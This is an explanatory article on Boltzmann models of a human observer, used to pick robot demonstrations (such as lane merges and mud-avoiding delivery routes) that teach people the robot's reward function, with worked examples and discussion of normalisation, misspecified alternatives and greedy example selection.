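# Boltzmann models of a human observer for choosing robot demonstrations that teach a reward function

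## What the robot is trying to teach, and to whom

A Boltzmann model of a human observer describes mathematically how a person might work out what a robot is optimising by watching it. The worse the robot's behaviour scores under a possible objective, the more the model lowers that objective's probability, following an exponential rule. The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in physics, in which states become exponentially rarer as their energy rises. Designers can use the model to choose which examples of a robot's behaviour to show people, so that they can later predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen it in.

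*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the way. The self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind the other car instead of cutting in front, because it puts safety far above speed. A passenger who knows this priority will expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be surprised and possibly frightened.

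Passengers would eventually learn the car's habits by riding in it, but Huang (2019) suggests in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis on the same problem, that this could take hours or even days. Much of that riding teaches them nothing. For example, a car tuned for speed and a car tuned for safety both hold the speed limit and stay in lane on an empty highway. Telling people the robot's numerical rewards and costs is no shortcut either. According to Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, earlier researchers who tried this found that it overwhelmed people once the task was complex. Passengers need only a rough sense of the trade-offs the car will make, and a few well-chosen examples might give them that.

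### Environments, trajectories and rewards

An environment, E, is one complete situation. For a car, it includes the lanes, the other cars' movements and the car's starting position. A trajectory, ξ, is the sequence of states and actions the robot goes through in that environment.

Reward features, φ, are the quantities that matter for the task, measured at every step: how close the other car is, say, or how sharply the robot accelerates. Adding them up along a trajectory gives its accumulated feature vector, μ(ξ), with one total per feature. The sum can include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A reward function assigns a weight to each feature, and the list of weights is the vector θ. The reward of a trajectory is then

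θ·μ(ξ),

which means: multiply each total by its weight and add the results. The linear form gives up less than it seems to, because a feature can itself be as complicated as the designer likes.

In a given environment, the optimal trajectory under θ is the trajectory ξ with the highest θ·μ(ξ). The robot's true weights are θ*. The observer, the person watching, does not know θ* and considers a set of candidate rewards, each a possible weight vector. Each example the robot shows is its optimal trajectory under θ* in one chosen environment.

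In an invented example, a car can merge in front of another car or behind it, and its reward depends on two features, closeness to the other car and delay. Merging in front gives 3 units of closeness and 1 of delay. Merging behind gives 1 of closeness and 4 of delay. The true weights are (−3, −1), so a unit of closeness is three times as bad as a unit of delay. The observer is also considering three other candidate pairs of weights.

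| Candidate reward (closeness, delay) | Reward of merging in front | Reward of merging behind | Shortfall of merging behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1), the true θ* | −10 | −7 | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | −7 | −6 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| (−1, −3) | −6 | −13 | 7 |

The car merges behind, since −7 is higher than −10. The last column gives the reward gap, which is the reward of the best trajectory under a candidate θ minus the reward, under the same θ, of the trajectory the robot showed. The gap is never negative, because no trajectory has a higher reward than the best one. It is zero for θ*, because the robot shows the trajectory that is best under θ*. Other candidates can also have a gap of zero, as (−2, −1) does. On an empty road, all four candidates would have a gap of zero, and the observer would learn nothing.

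### Reading a reward off behaviour

The models treat the observer as a Bayesian reasoner, someone who holds degrees of belief and revises them by the rules of probability. Before watching, the observer gives each candidate a probability P(θ), the prior. The likelihood, P(ξ | θ), is how probable the observer would find the shown trajectory if θ were the robot's reward. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 across the candidates, gives the posterior: the belief after watching. With n examples the likelihoods multiply,

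P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ),

because once θ and the environments are fixed, seeing one trajectory says nothing further about the next. The whole question of how people learn from examples then comes down to the choice of likelihood.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to optimise it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. Engineers developed IRL so that machines could learn from people, for instance by recovering a driver's preferences from recorded trips. The problem has no unique solution. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many weight vectors make the same behaviour optimal, and that a vector of zeros makes any behaviour optimal. A Bayesian observer handles this by spreading belief over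 every reward function that fits the behaviour.

Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so the robot knows its reward and gives demonstrations, and the human infers the reward from them. The robot must predict how the human will solve this IRL problem, but it doesn't need to solve one itself.

### Teaching by choosing examples

Algorithmic teaching, also called machine teaching, is the practice of choosing examples by computing their effect on a model of the learner. The teacher already knows the answer but needs examples to convey it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot transfer that knowledge directly to a student. The geologist has to choose rocks to show, and a good model of how students generalise would help in choosing them.

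A good teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, using labelled points. It needs on the order of 1,000 points if they are random, and about 10 if it can choose which points to have labelled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, one just on either side. But the teacher's choice is only as good as its model of the learner. Zhu and colleagues also show a case in which a single data point teaches one kind of statistical learner perfectly and leaves a slightly different kind with the wrong answer.

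Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, brought this method to IRL. They imagine an agent that prefers to reach its target through green areas. From one starting point, the agent takes the green road when it could have taken another, which reveals the preference. A second starting point reveals nothing, and a third reveals only a preference about the length of the road. Their algorithm looks for starting points like the first. On four small navigation tasks, the learner, a computer program rather than a person, needed roughly 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well when they were chosen at random instead of by the algorithm.

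The algorithm scores a demonstration by how many of the possible weight vectors it eliminates, and elimination also gives the simplest model of a human observer. The exact-inference observer rules out every candidate reward under which the shown trajectory is not perfectly optimal. In terms of the reward gap,

P(ξ | θ) = 1 if the reward gap under θ is zero, and 0 otherwise.

If the observer starts with equal belief in all candidates, the candidates that haven't been ruled out remain equally likely. In the invented case, each of the four candidates starts with a probability of one quarter. When the car merges behind, the observer rules out (−1, −1) and (−1, −3), and the remaining two each have a probability of one half.

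In a second environment, the traffic behind is thicker, so merging behind causes 6 units of delay. Under θ* the car still merges behind, with a reward of −9 against −10 for merging in front. Under (−2, −1) merging in front would now be better, at −7 against −8, so the exact-inference observer discards that candidate and is certain of θ*. The second environment alone would have eliminated all three rivals, so a robot that assumed this observer would show only that example.

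Real people are unlikely to manage exact inference, because they do not see the exact position and speed of everything on the road and cannot reliably tell a trajectory that is optimal under some candidate reward function from one that is slightly worse. The case against (−2, −1) rests on a difference of one unit, which the exact-inference observer treats the same as a gap of 7 or 70. The Boltzmann observer instead lowers a candidate's probability more when the gap is larger.

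### Where the idea came from

The idea comes partly from cognitive science. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people explain others' actions by assuming that others act more or less rationally and reasoning backwards to their goals. They tested this in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The ratings followed the Bayesian models closely, and they reflected what the dot could have done as well as what it did. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants gave a lower rating to the goal that lay straight through the gap. A parameter β set how much randomness the models allowed in the dot's choices.

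This is good evidence that people invert a model of planning, at least in mazes, but weaker evidence for Huang and colleagues' use of that idea. A viewer can often see a goal, because it is a place that something is moving towards. A trade-off between closeness and delay has no location, and it can be the only difference between two cars with the same destination. In Narayan's more recent and more directly relevant experiment, people learned to predict two robots in small grid worlds. Participants whose reasoning resembled IRL made the best predictions, which supports the model as an account of successful learners, but other participants learned in different ways.

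These models also have an origin in engineering. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Drivers do not always take the best route, so eliminating every reward function that conflicted with the data would have been useless, since one bad turn could rule out the correct one. Their method, maximum-entropy IRL, makes a path exponentially more probable the higher its reward, so a slightly poor route counts only slightly against a candidate reward function. Huang and colleagues attributed the imprecision to the person watching instead of the person demonstrating, and arrived at a likelihood of the same exponential form.

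Sandy Huang, David Held, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan first presented the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*. Its abstract states the central claim, that people taught by a robot will not perform exact inference. The 2017 conference paper described a family of inexact observers, including the Boltzmann observer, and tested the resulting examples on people in a simulated driving task. A journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, appeared in *Autonomous Robots* in 2019. Huang's thesis, from the same year, has a chapter on the work that adds simulations of what happens when the robot's model of the observer is wrong.

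### What the model takes for granted

Throughout this work the robot acts optimally under θ*. It chooses which environments to show but does not change its behaviour in order to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) found that people do change how they act when they mean to teach a task and not just perform it. Huang's general framework allows a robot to exaggerate in the same way, but the thesis excludes this for reward functions as a simplification. This restriction ensures that the observer sees only what the robot would really do, but it also limits the method to robots whose behaviour optimises a single reward function. Huang uses a different technique for learned policies that may not do so.

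The modeled observer does not take into account that they are being taught. The likelihood measures how well a trajectory fits a candidate reward function in the given environment, but does not account for someone having chosen that environment for a reason. A shrewd passenger might infer more from that choice.

The observer also knows which features matter and is unsure only of the weights. Huang tested this strong assumption in simulation by giving artificial observers the wrong features. Teaching worked much less well when they overlooked one of the car's five features, either acceleration or turning. For the exact-inference observer, this happened because half of the example trajectories were no longer optimal under the correct weights for the remaining four features, so the observer rejected the correct weights along with the wrong ones. Observers who considered a feature that the robot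 ignored learned as well as observers with the right list. That result is a little generous, because Huang counted any candidate with the right trade-offs among the shared features as a success, whatever weight it put on the extra one. Overlooking a feature seems the more likely failure in practice, since someone watching a video of a car cannot feel it brake.

Finally, θ* is among the candidates. A Bayesian observer can never come to believe in a reward that was not on the original list, so a robot with an unusual reward could at best lead people to the nearest one they had considered. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later study of robots that teach people, counts this as a limitation of the approach, along with the practical problem that computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Cakmak and Lopes had avoided a fixed list by measuring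 how much of the whole space of weights a demonstration rules out, but their measure depends on an observer who rules weights out entirely.

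## How one example changes the observer's belief

The Boltzmann observer judges each candidate reward θ by its reward gap for the shown trajectory ξ. As a formula, the gap is

gap(θ, ξ) = max θ·μ(ξ′) − θ·μ(ξ),

where the maximum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the robot could have taken in that environment. The likelihood follows from the gap:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ)).

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and λ is the inverse temperature, a positive number that sets how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. A gap of zero gives a weight of 1. Larger gaps give smaller weights, but the weight never reaches zero, so the observer never rules out a candidate completely. Huang and colleagues intended this rule to model people who have difficulty comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. They also tried observers who compare the trajectories themselves rather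 than their rewards.

### How the evidence adds up

The effect of an example is easiest to see in the odds of the true reward θ* against a single rival θ. The rescaling in Bayes' rule cancels out of this comparison, and θ* has a weight of 1, so

P(θ* | ξ) / P(θ | ξ) = [P(θ*) / P(θ)] · exp(λ · gap(θ, ξ)).

Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds against the rival grow by λ times the gap, and after n examples they have grown by

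λ · [gap(θ, ξ₁) + … + gap(θ, ξₙ)].

The gaps add up across examples, so the order of the examples makes no difference, and ten gaps of 0.2 count as much as one gap of 2. Because gaps are never negative, no example can improve a rival reward function's odds against the true one. But if a rival's gap is zero in every example, its odds stay the same however many examples the robot shows.

Each candidate's gap is measured in its own units. Doubling all of a candidate's weights leaves its preferred trajectories unchanged but doubles its gaps, so the observer would lose belief in it twice as fast. A designer therefore has to put the candidates on a common scale to compare their gaps, for instance by giving one weight the same value in all of them.

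### A delivery robot and a patch of mud

In an invented example, a delivery robot loses 1 point of reward for every step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. The observer knows the penalty for a step but not the penalty for mud, and considers four possible values for it: 0, 1, 3 and 6. Each starts with a probability of one quarter, and λ is 1.

In the first environment, mud lies on the straight route, and going round it takes two extra steps. The robot takes the detour because the penalty for two steps is smaller than the penalty for mud. If mud had no penalty, the detour would earn 2 less reward than the straight route, so that candidate has a gap of 2. If the mud penalty were 1, the detour would earn 1 less, so the gap is 1. Under the other two candidates, the detour is the best route and the gap is zero.

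In the second environment, the detour takes four extra steps, and the robot crosses the mud. Crossing is best unless the penalty for mud is 6, in which case the detour would have given a reward 2 higher.

| Candidate mud cost | Gap when the robot goes round | Weight | Belief after this example | Gap when the robot crosses | Weight | Belief after both examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
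| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.08 |

Each row's belief is the product of its weights divided by the sum of the products for all rows. After both examples, the products are 0.135, 0.368, 1 and 0.135, which add up to about 1.64, so the belief for the row with product 1 is 1 divided by 1.64, or 0.61.

The detour suggests that mud costs at least 2, and the crossing suggests that it costs at most 4. An exact-inference observer would combine these bounds and be certain of 3. The Boltzmann observer still assigns probability 0.22 to a mud cost of 1, because the only evidence against it is that the detour would then cost 1 more than the best route. The probability of free mud rises from 0.05 to 0.08 after the second example, but only because the observer moves probability from a cost of 6 to the other costs, which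 leaves the odds of 3 against 0 unchanged.

Showing both examples a second time would raise the modeled observer's belief in the true cost to 0.85, because the model multiplies in their likelihoods again. This is probably unrealistic, since a person who watches the same clip twice learns little the second time.

### Noise in the robot or noise in the observer

The same exponential appears in maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues used to learn taxi drivers' preferences. They wanted a probability for every path, such that the average feature totals matched those of the recorded trips. Many distributions do this. They chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that shows no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. With λ written out, it is

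P(ξ | θ) = exp(λ θ·μ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(λ θ·μ(ξ′)).

Dividing by Z(θ), a sum over all possible trajectories, makes their probabilities add up to 1. Ziebart and colleagues did not use a separate λ because they were fitting θ and could make its weights as large as needed to fit the data.

This model attributes the noise to the driver, whereas Huang and colleagues attribute it to the observer. They state that both kinds of noise lead to the same model, and *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) repeats this claim. The claim is true for the normalised likelihood, but not for the unnormalised one that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments.

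To see why, write R(θ) for the reward of the best trajectory under θ. The top of the maximum-entropy formula splits into two factors:

exp(λ θ·μ(ξ)) = exp(λ R(θ)) · exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ)).

The factor exp(λ R(θ)) is the same for every trajectory, so anyone comparing trajectories under one candidate can drop it. Huang and colleagues drop it in their derivation. But an observer using Bayes' rule compares candidates for one trajectory, and R(θ) differs from candidate to candidate, so dropping the factor changes the posterior. Dividing by the sum over trajectories first removes the difficulty, because the factor then appears above and below the line and cancels:

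exp(λ θ·μ(ξ)) / Σ exp(λ θ·μ(ξ′)) = exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ)) / Σ exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ′)).

Each optimal trajectory adds 1 to the sum on the right, N(θ), and each worse one adds a fraction, so N(θ) is roughly the number of good options the robot had under θ. The normalised likelihood is the unnormalised likelihood divided by N(θ).

For the robot that goes round the mud, there are two routes to count.

| Candidate mud cost | Unnormalised likelihood | N(θ) | Normalised likelihood | Belief, normalised |
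|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.368 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 (true) | 1 | 1.368 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.018 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The normalised observer now favours a mud cost of 6 over the true cost of 3. The detour is the best route under both, but it beats the straight route by 4 if mud costs 6 and by only 1 if mud costs 3. Normalising gives more weight to candidates under which the shown route wins by a larger margin.

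A detour is evidence for a mud cost of 6 over 3 only if the robot's choices are noisy. A noisy robot would go round about 73% of the time if the cost were 3, and about 98% of the time if it were 6. If the cost were 3, the robot would sometimes cross, and those crossings would correct an observer who had come to favour 6. But the robot in this problem always takes its best route, which is to go round at either cost, so the observer is never corrected. After ten identical detours, the normalised observer would favour 6 over 3 by about 19 to 1, while the unnormalised observer would still consider them equally likely.

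The unnormalised form is therefore safer for a robot that always behaves optimally, but it may not describe people better. Someone who sees a robot take a detour around mud might well conclude, mistakenly, that it strongly dislikes mud, and the normalised form would predict that mistake.

Huang and colleagues left the likelihood unnormalised, following other work on algorithmic teaching. They report in a footnote that normalising it gave very similar results, but they give no figures. The mud example suggests that the similarity depends on which examples the robot shows. After the detour alone, the two forms give different leading candidates. After the detour and the crossing, the true cost leads under both, at 0.61 without normalising and 0.52 with it.

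The unnormalised form makes more sense as the chance that the observer accepts the shown trajectory as optimal under θ than as the probability of seeing that trajectory, since the weights of all the trajectories under one candidate can add up to more than 1. The same can happen under the exact-inference rule, which gives a 1 to every optimal trajectory even when there are several.

The term "exact" can also be misleading, because Huang's thesis uses it in two senses. In chapter 2, Huang illustrates the method with a small grid in which a robot prefers one goal to another and avoids grey squares. The likelihood there is proportional to the exponentiated reward of the trajectory, and Huang calls this an "exact-inference model" because the person sees the whole trajectory, computes its reward without error and updates fully. In chapter 3, "exact" describes the likelihood itself and refers to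 observers who eliminate candidates. The same exponential therefore appears among the approximate-inference models, since it lowers a candidate's probability without eliminating it. The 2017 paper also uses "exact" in the chapter 3 sense.

### Computing the sum over alternatives

Computing the gap requires only the best trajectory under each candidate, which a planning algorithm can find. Computing the normalised form requires a sum over all trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by working backwards. They gave the final states a value of 1, then computed each earlier state's value by summing, over the available actions, the exponentiated reward times the value of the resulting state. The value at the starting state is the required sum. Their model of Pittsburgh's road network had more than 300,000 segments, and for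 speed they compared each recorded path only with a smaller class of reasonably good paths.

A robot arm or a car moves through continuous space, so its possible trajectories cannot be listed, and a backward pass is rarely practical. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) group roboticists' shortcuts into three kinds: leave out Z(θ), estimate it from a random sample of trajectories, or replace it with its largest term. Dividing by the largest term, exp(λ R(θ)), gives exactly exp(−λ · gap(θ, ξ)), so Huang and colleagues' unnormalised rule is also a common approximation to the normalised one. Hoegerman and Losey prove that the error of this approximation vanishes as the inverse temperature grows, provided each candidate has a single best trajectory. If two trajectories tie for best under some candidate, N(θ) approaches 2 instead of 1, and the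 two forms still differ by a factor of two for that candidate.

Leaving out Z(θ) altogether is a much worse shortcut. The observer then compares raw rewards across candidates. In the first mud environment, the detour touches no mud, so its reward is the same under all four candidates and the observer learns nothing. In the second, the reward for crossing falls as the mud penalty rises, so the observer favours the candidate with no penalty. After both examples, the observer assigns probability 0.70 to no penalty and 0.04 to the true penalty.

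Hoegerman and Losey give a similar case, in which a robot must work out whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. A perfectly horizontal cup scores −5 under the reward for horizontal cups and about −1.6 under the reward for vertical ones. A learner that leaves out the normaliser concludes that the person wants the cup vertical, even though −5 is the highest possible score under the horizontal reward and −1.6 is the lowest possible under the vertical one. They show that, for linear rewards with weight vectors of length 1, leaving out the normaliser is safe only when the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero, which is hard to arrange in practice.

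They also tested the shortcuts on 100 simulated teachers in each of three tasks. Leaving out the normaliser gave the largest errors in every task. The smallest errors came from a method that generates an extra trajectory for each reward it considers, so that the unknown sums cancel. This method also beat the three shortcuts when ten people physically corrected a robot arm. However, these tests involved robots learning from people, and the simulated teachers were designed to be noisy. The results show which method best approximates the normalised formula, but not whether that formula describes a person watching a robot.

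### Alternatives the robot did not have

Both forms depend on which trajectories the observer believes were possible. The normalised likelihood sums over all of them, and the gap uses the best one. The robot's designer might know this set exactly, but the observer has to guess it.

Suppose the robot crosses the mud in the second environment and the observer has not noticed that a detour exists. Every candidate then has a gap of zero, so the observer learns nothing. If the observer instead believes there is a detour of only one extra step, when in fact a fence blocks it, the robot seems to have chosen mud over that step. The true cost of 3 now has a gap of 2, and the observer's belief in it falls from 0.25 to 0.06. The guarantee that an example never lowers belief in the truth fails here because it assumes that the observer and the robot consider the same alternatives.

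A passenger who can't see a cyclist in the car's blind spot might easily think that the car could have changed lanes, and conclude that it is more cautious than it is.

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proves a similar asymmetry for robots that learn from people. In its example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick tries to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling most of it. A robot that assumes the person could have produced any trajectory concludes that they wanted to spill it. At worst, a robot that assumes the person had too many alternatives becomes certain of the wrong reward, whereas one that assumes too few learns nothing. When ten students taught an arm three tasks that they couldn't demonstrate properly, the robot inferred their aims more accurately if it compared their attempts only with similar or simpler ones.

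Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured how much performance a learner loses when it is wrong about which alternatives the demonstrator could choose from. They simulated a demonstrator crossing grid worlds that contained lava, and gave the learner a set of alternatives that differed from the demonstrator's in one of five ways. The median loss was zero in all five, so a wrong set often did not change the learner's behaviour. Losses were largest when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best trajectory was in the learner's set but not the demonstrator's. In another case, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered and rejected other routes. This small misunderstanding gave the learner a badly wrong belief.

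Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a learner who assumes too many alternatives becomes overconfident, and they found the same in simulations. But in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, such learners tended to be underconfident. The proof takes the inverse temperature to infinity, so that each example either keeps or eliminates a candidate, and the result may not hold for a more cautious learner. Both papers still support making sure that the person watching can see what prevented the robot from doing something better.

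### Near-duplicate trajectories

The Boltzmann model can distort the predicted probabilities even when the set of alternatives is correct, because its normalised form counts each trajectory separately. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes someone choosing between two equally good routes, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The model gives each a probability of one half. If two more routes that barely differ from the existing right-hand one are added, the probability of going left drops to one quarter, although the person faces much the same choice as before.

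Economists and psychologists had noticed this problem in models of choice between separate options. Bobu and colleagues argue that it is worse for robots because trajectories form a continuum, so every trajectory has near-copies and some have many more than others.

Adding extra routes that are copies of existing ones, with the same costs, changes how much an observer learns from an example. The table gives the observer's odds that mud has a cost of 3 rather than 0, starting from even odds, after the robot takes one particular two-step detour.

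| Routes in the environment | Odds, normalised | Odds, unnormalised |
|---|---|---|
| One detour, one crossing | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Ten detours, one crossing | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| One detour, ten crossings | 16 | 7.4 |

Adding copies of the route the robot took makes the normalised observer learn less, and adding copies of the route it avoided makes the observer learn more. Neither affects the unnormalised observer, because the gap depends only on the best alternative, and copying a route does not make it any better. The objection is therefore serious for the normalised form but does not apply to the unnormalised rule that Huang and colleagues used. However, under that rule, even truly different alternatives have no effect unless they are the best.

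Bobu and colleagues keep the sum but make similar trajectories share their weight. Their model, LESS, is

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(θ·μ(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where s measures the similarity of two trajectories' feature totals and falls off as they move apart. Three nearly identical routes then count for about as much as one.

In a test of the Boltzmann model and LESS, people chose routes through a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A different group of 37 people saw two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result is clear evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but weaker evidence for LESS, because a group of 37 is too small to confirm a prediction precisely, and participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes for reasons that neither model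 covered. The test also didn't ask participants to interpret anyone else's choice, so people might choose as LESS predicts and still reason differently when they watch a robot.

In simulation, the model that the demonstrator followed, whether LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the reward better than the other. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominated the result each time, which would make the answers stable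 but not necessarily right.

The same problem has since come up in training language models on people's comparisons of two responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes exact copies, which are easy to handle by merging their data, from approximate ones, such as two responses that differ by a synonym. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that the standard method, which applies the exponential rule to two responses at a time, is not robust to approximate copies. Reweighting the training objective makes it robust, as long as people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses. Like LESS, this version changes the weighting and keeps the exponential rule.

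### Whole trajectories or single actions

An observer could also judge the robot one action at a time. Some earlier versions of Bayesian IRL did this with

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(λ Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good paths from A to B to show how action-level models can go wrong. Path 3 separates from the others at the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a stretch of road before they divide. A trajectory-level model gives each path a probability of one third. An action-level model gives path 3 one half, because there is only one alternative to it at the first junction, and gives paths 1 and 2 one quarter each. The action-level probabilities change on the way back from B to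 A, although the paths are the same. In general, action-level models favour paths with fewer junctions, and the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable. Huang gives this as a reason to prefer likelihoods defined on whole trajectories.

The action-level model did only slightly worse on the taxi data. Its predicted routes shared 77.3% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 78.8% for maximum-entropy IRL. This criticism also partly conflicts with the one about duplicates. If paths 1 and 2 are nearly identical, LESS would also give them about a quarter each. The action-level model produces this split only by coincidence, though, because it groups paths by where they divide, whether or not they are alike.

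The unnormalised rule gives a trajectory the same weight whether the observer judges it action by action or as a whole, provided that actions have certain outcomes and later steps count in full. The loss from each action is the most reward the robot could still have collected before taking it, minus the most it can collect by taking it. These losses add up along the trajectory to the reward gap, so multiplying exp(−λ · loss) over all the steps gives exp(−λ · gap). All three paths between A and B have a weight of 1 in either direction.

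## How the robot picks the examples

A robot that can predict how each example will change the observer's belief can search for examples that lead to the right one. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, the robot chooses n environments so as to make

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

as large as possible, where ξᵢ is its optimal trajectory in the i-th environment.

Huang derives this objective from a more general one. In the thesis, each example's score is the increase it produces in the logarithm of the observer's belief in θ*. In the sum of these scores, the intermediate beliefs cancel, leaving only the final belief and the prior. Because the prior is fixed, the total depends only on the final belief, and the robot gets no higher total for teaching quickly.

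The objective treats all wrong beliefs alike. If an observer settles on a candidate reward that produces almost the same driving as θ*, the error counts as much as mistaking a cautious car for a reckless one.

### What the robot has to shrink

If the observer starts with equal belief in every candidate and uses the unnormalised likelihood, the objective has a simple form. The true reward keeps its weight of 1, and a wrong candidate θ has a weight of exp(−λ · G(θ)), where G(θ) is the total of its gaps over all n examples. The belief in θ* is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

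P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) = 1 / (1 + S), where S = Σ exp(−λ · G(θ)).

The sum S includes only the wrong candidates. It starts equal to the number of wrong candidates, and examples can only lower it. After the delivery robot's two trips past the mud, S was 0.135 + 0.368 + 0.135, or 0.64, which gives the belief of 0.61 found earlier. The robot should therefore choose examples that make S small.

A new example with a gap of g under a wrong candidate lowers that candidate's term in S by

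exp(−λ · G(θ)) · (1 − exp(−λ · g)).

The first factor is the candidate's remaining weight, and the second is the fraction of that weight the new example removes. An example can remove little from a candidate that has already lost most of its weight, so the robot does better to choose examples that count against candidates that still have a lot.

If five wrong candidates lead to the same behaviour as θ* in every available environment, each keeps its weight of 1, and no choice of examples can raise the belief in θ* above one sixth. An observer who believed any of the six would still predict the robot correctly in those environments, so a low score doesn't always indicate poor teaching.

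### A grid world with two goals

The small grid from Huang's thesis illustrates the objective. The robot can finish on a dark blue square or a light blue square, and some of the other squares are grey. Under θ*, the dark blue square is worth 10, the light blue square 1 and each grey square −10. The observer knows that one goal is worth 10 and the other 1, but not which is which, and doesn't know whether grey squares are worth −10 or 0, so there are four candidate reward functions. Rewards shrink by a tenth with each step of delay. The grid is fixed, so the robot chooses only where to start.

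The best starting point is the white square closest to the light blue goal. From there, the robot ignores the nearby goal and walks all the way around the grey squares to the dark goal. This walk shows that it much prefers the dark goal and that it avoids grey squares. If the robot starts next to the dark goal, it steps onto it, which reveals nothing about grey squares.

The table shows the size of the difference for some invented distances, using the reward-gap rule with λ = 1. From one start, the light goal is one step away, and the dark goal is eight steps away around the grey squares or four steps across two of them. From the other start, the distances to the two goals are swapped.

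| Candidate (dark, light, grey) | Gap, starting beside the light goal | Gap, starting beside the dark goal |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, −10), the true θ* | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0 |
| (1, 10, −10) | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| (1, 10, 0) | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| S | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Belief in θ* | 0.92 | 0.49 |

From either start, the observer learns which goal the robot prefers. Only the long walk is evidence against the candidate reward function in which grey squares carry no penalty, because a robot with that reward function would have cut across them.

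### Building the list one example at a time

In the driving study, the robot had 21,216 highway environments to choose from. There are about 5 × 10³⁶ ways to choose ten of them, far too many to check, so Huang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever example helps most at that point.

1. Draw a set of candidate rewards at random and give each the same prior probability. Huang used 1,000 candidates, because the exact calculation would require an integral over every possible weight vector.
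2. For each environment, find the robot's optimal trajectory under θ* and the best trajectory under every candidate, and compute the gaps.
3. For each environment, work out what the observer's belief in θ* would be if the robot showed that example next.
4. Add the environment with the highest result to the list.
5. Update the modeled observer's belief and return to step 3. Stop after ten examples, or earlier if no environment would raise the belief in θ*.

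Step 2 takes the most work, because 1,000 candidates and 21,216 environments produce about 21 million planning problems. The best trajectory under a candidate depends only on the candidate and the environment, not on the observer's beliefs or λ, so Huang computed all the trajectories and the distances between them in advance. Each round of selection then needed only simple arithmetic on stored numbers. The program produced a full sequence in under a minute, including the time to choose λ but not the earlier planning, which probably took much longer.

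Huang's published algorithm does not remove an environment from the pool after choosing it, so it can choose the same one again. For an observer who eliminates candidates outright, a repeat rules out nothing new, so the algorithm stops early. A Boltzmann observer's belief in θ* increases with every repeat of an informative example, so in theory the algorithm would continue to the limit of ten examples. No sequence in the study had more than eight, perhaps because Huang and colleagues dropped repeats or because the remaining gains were too small for the computer to register.

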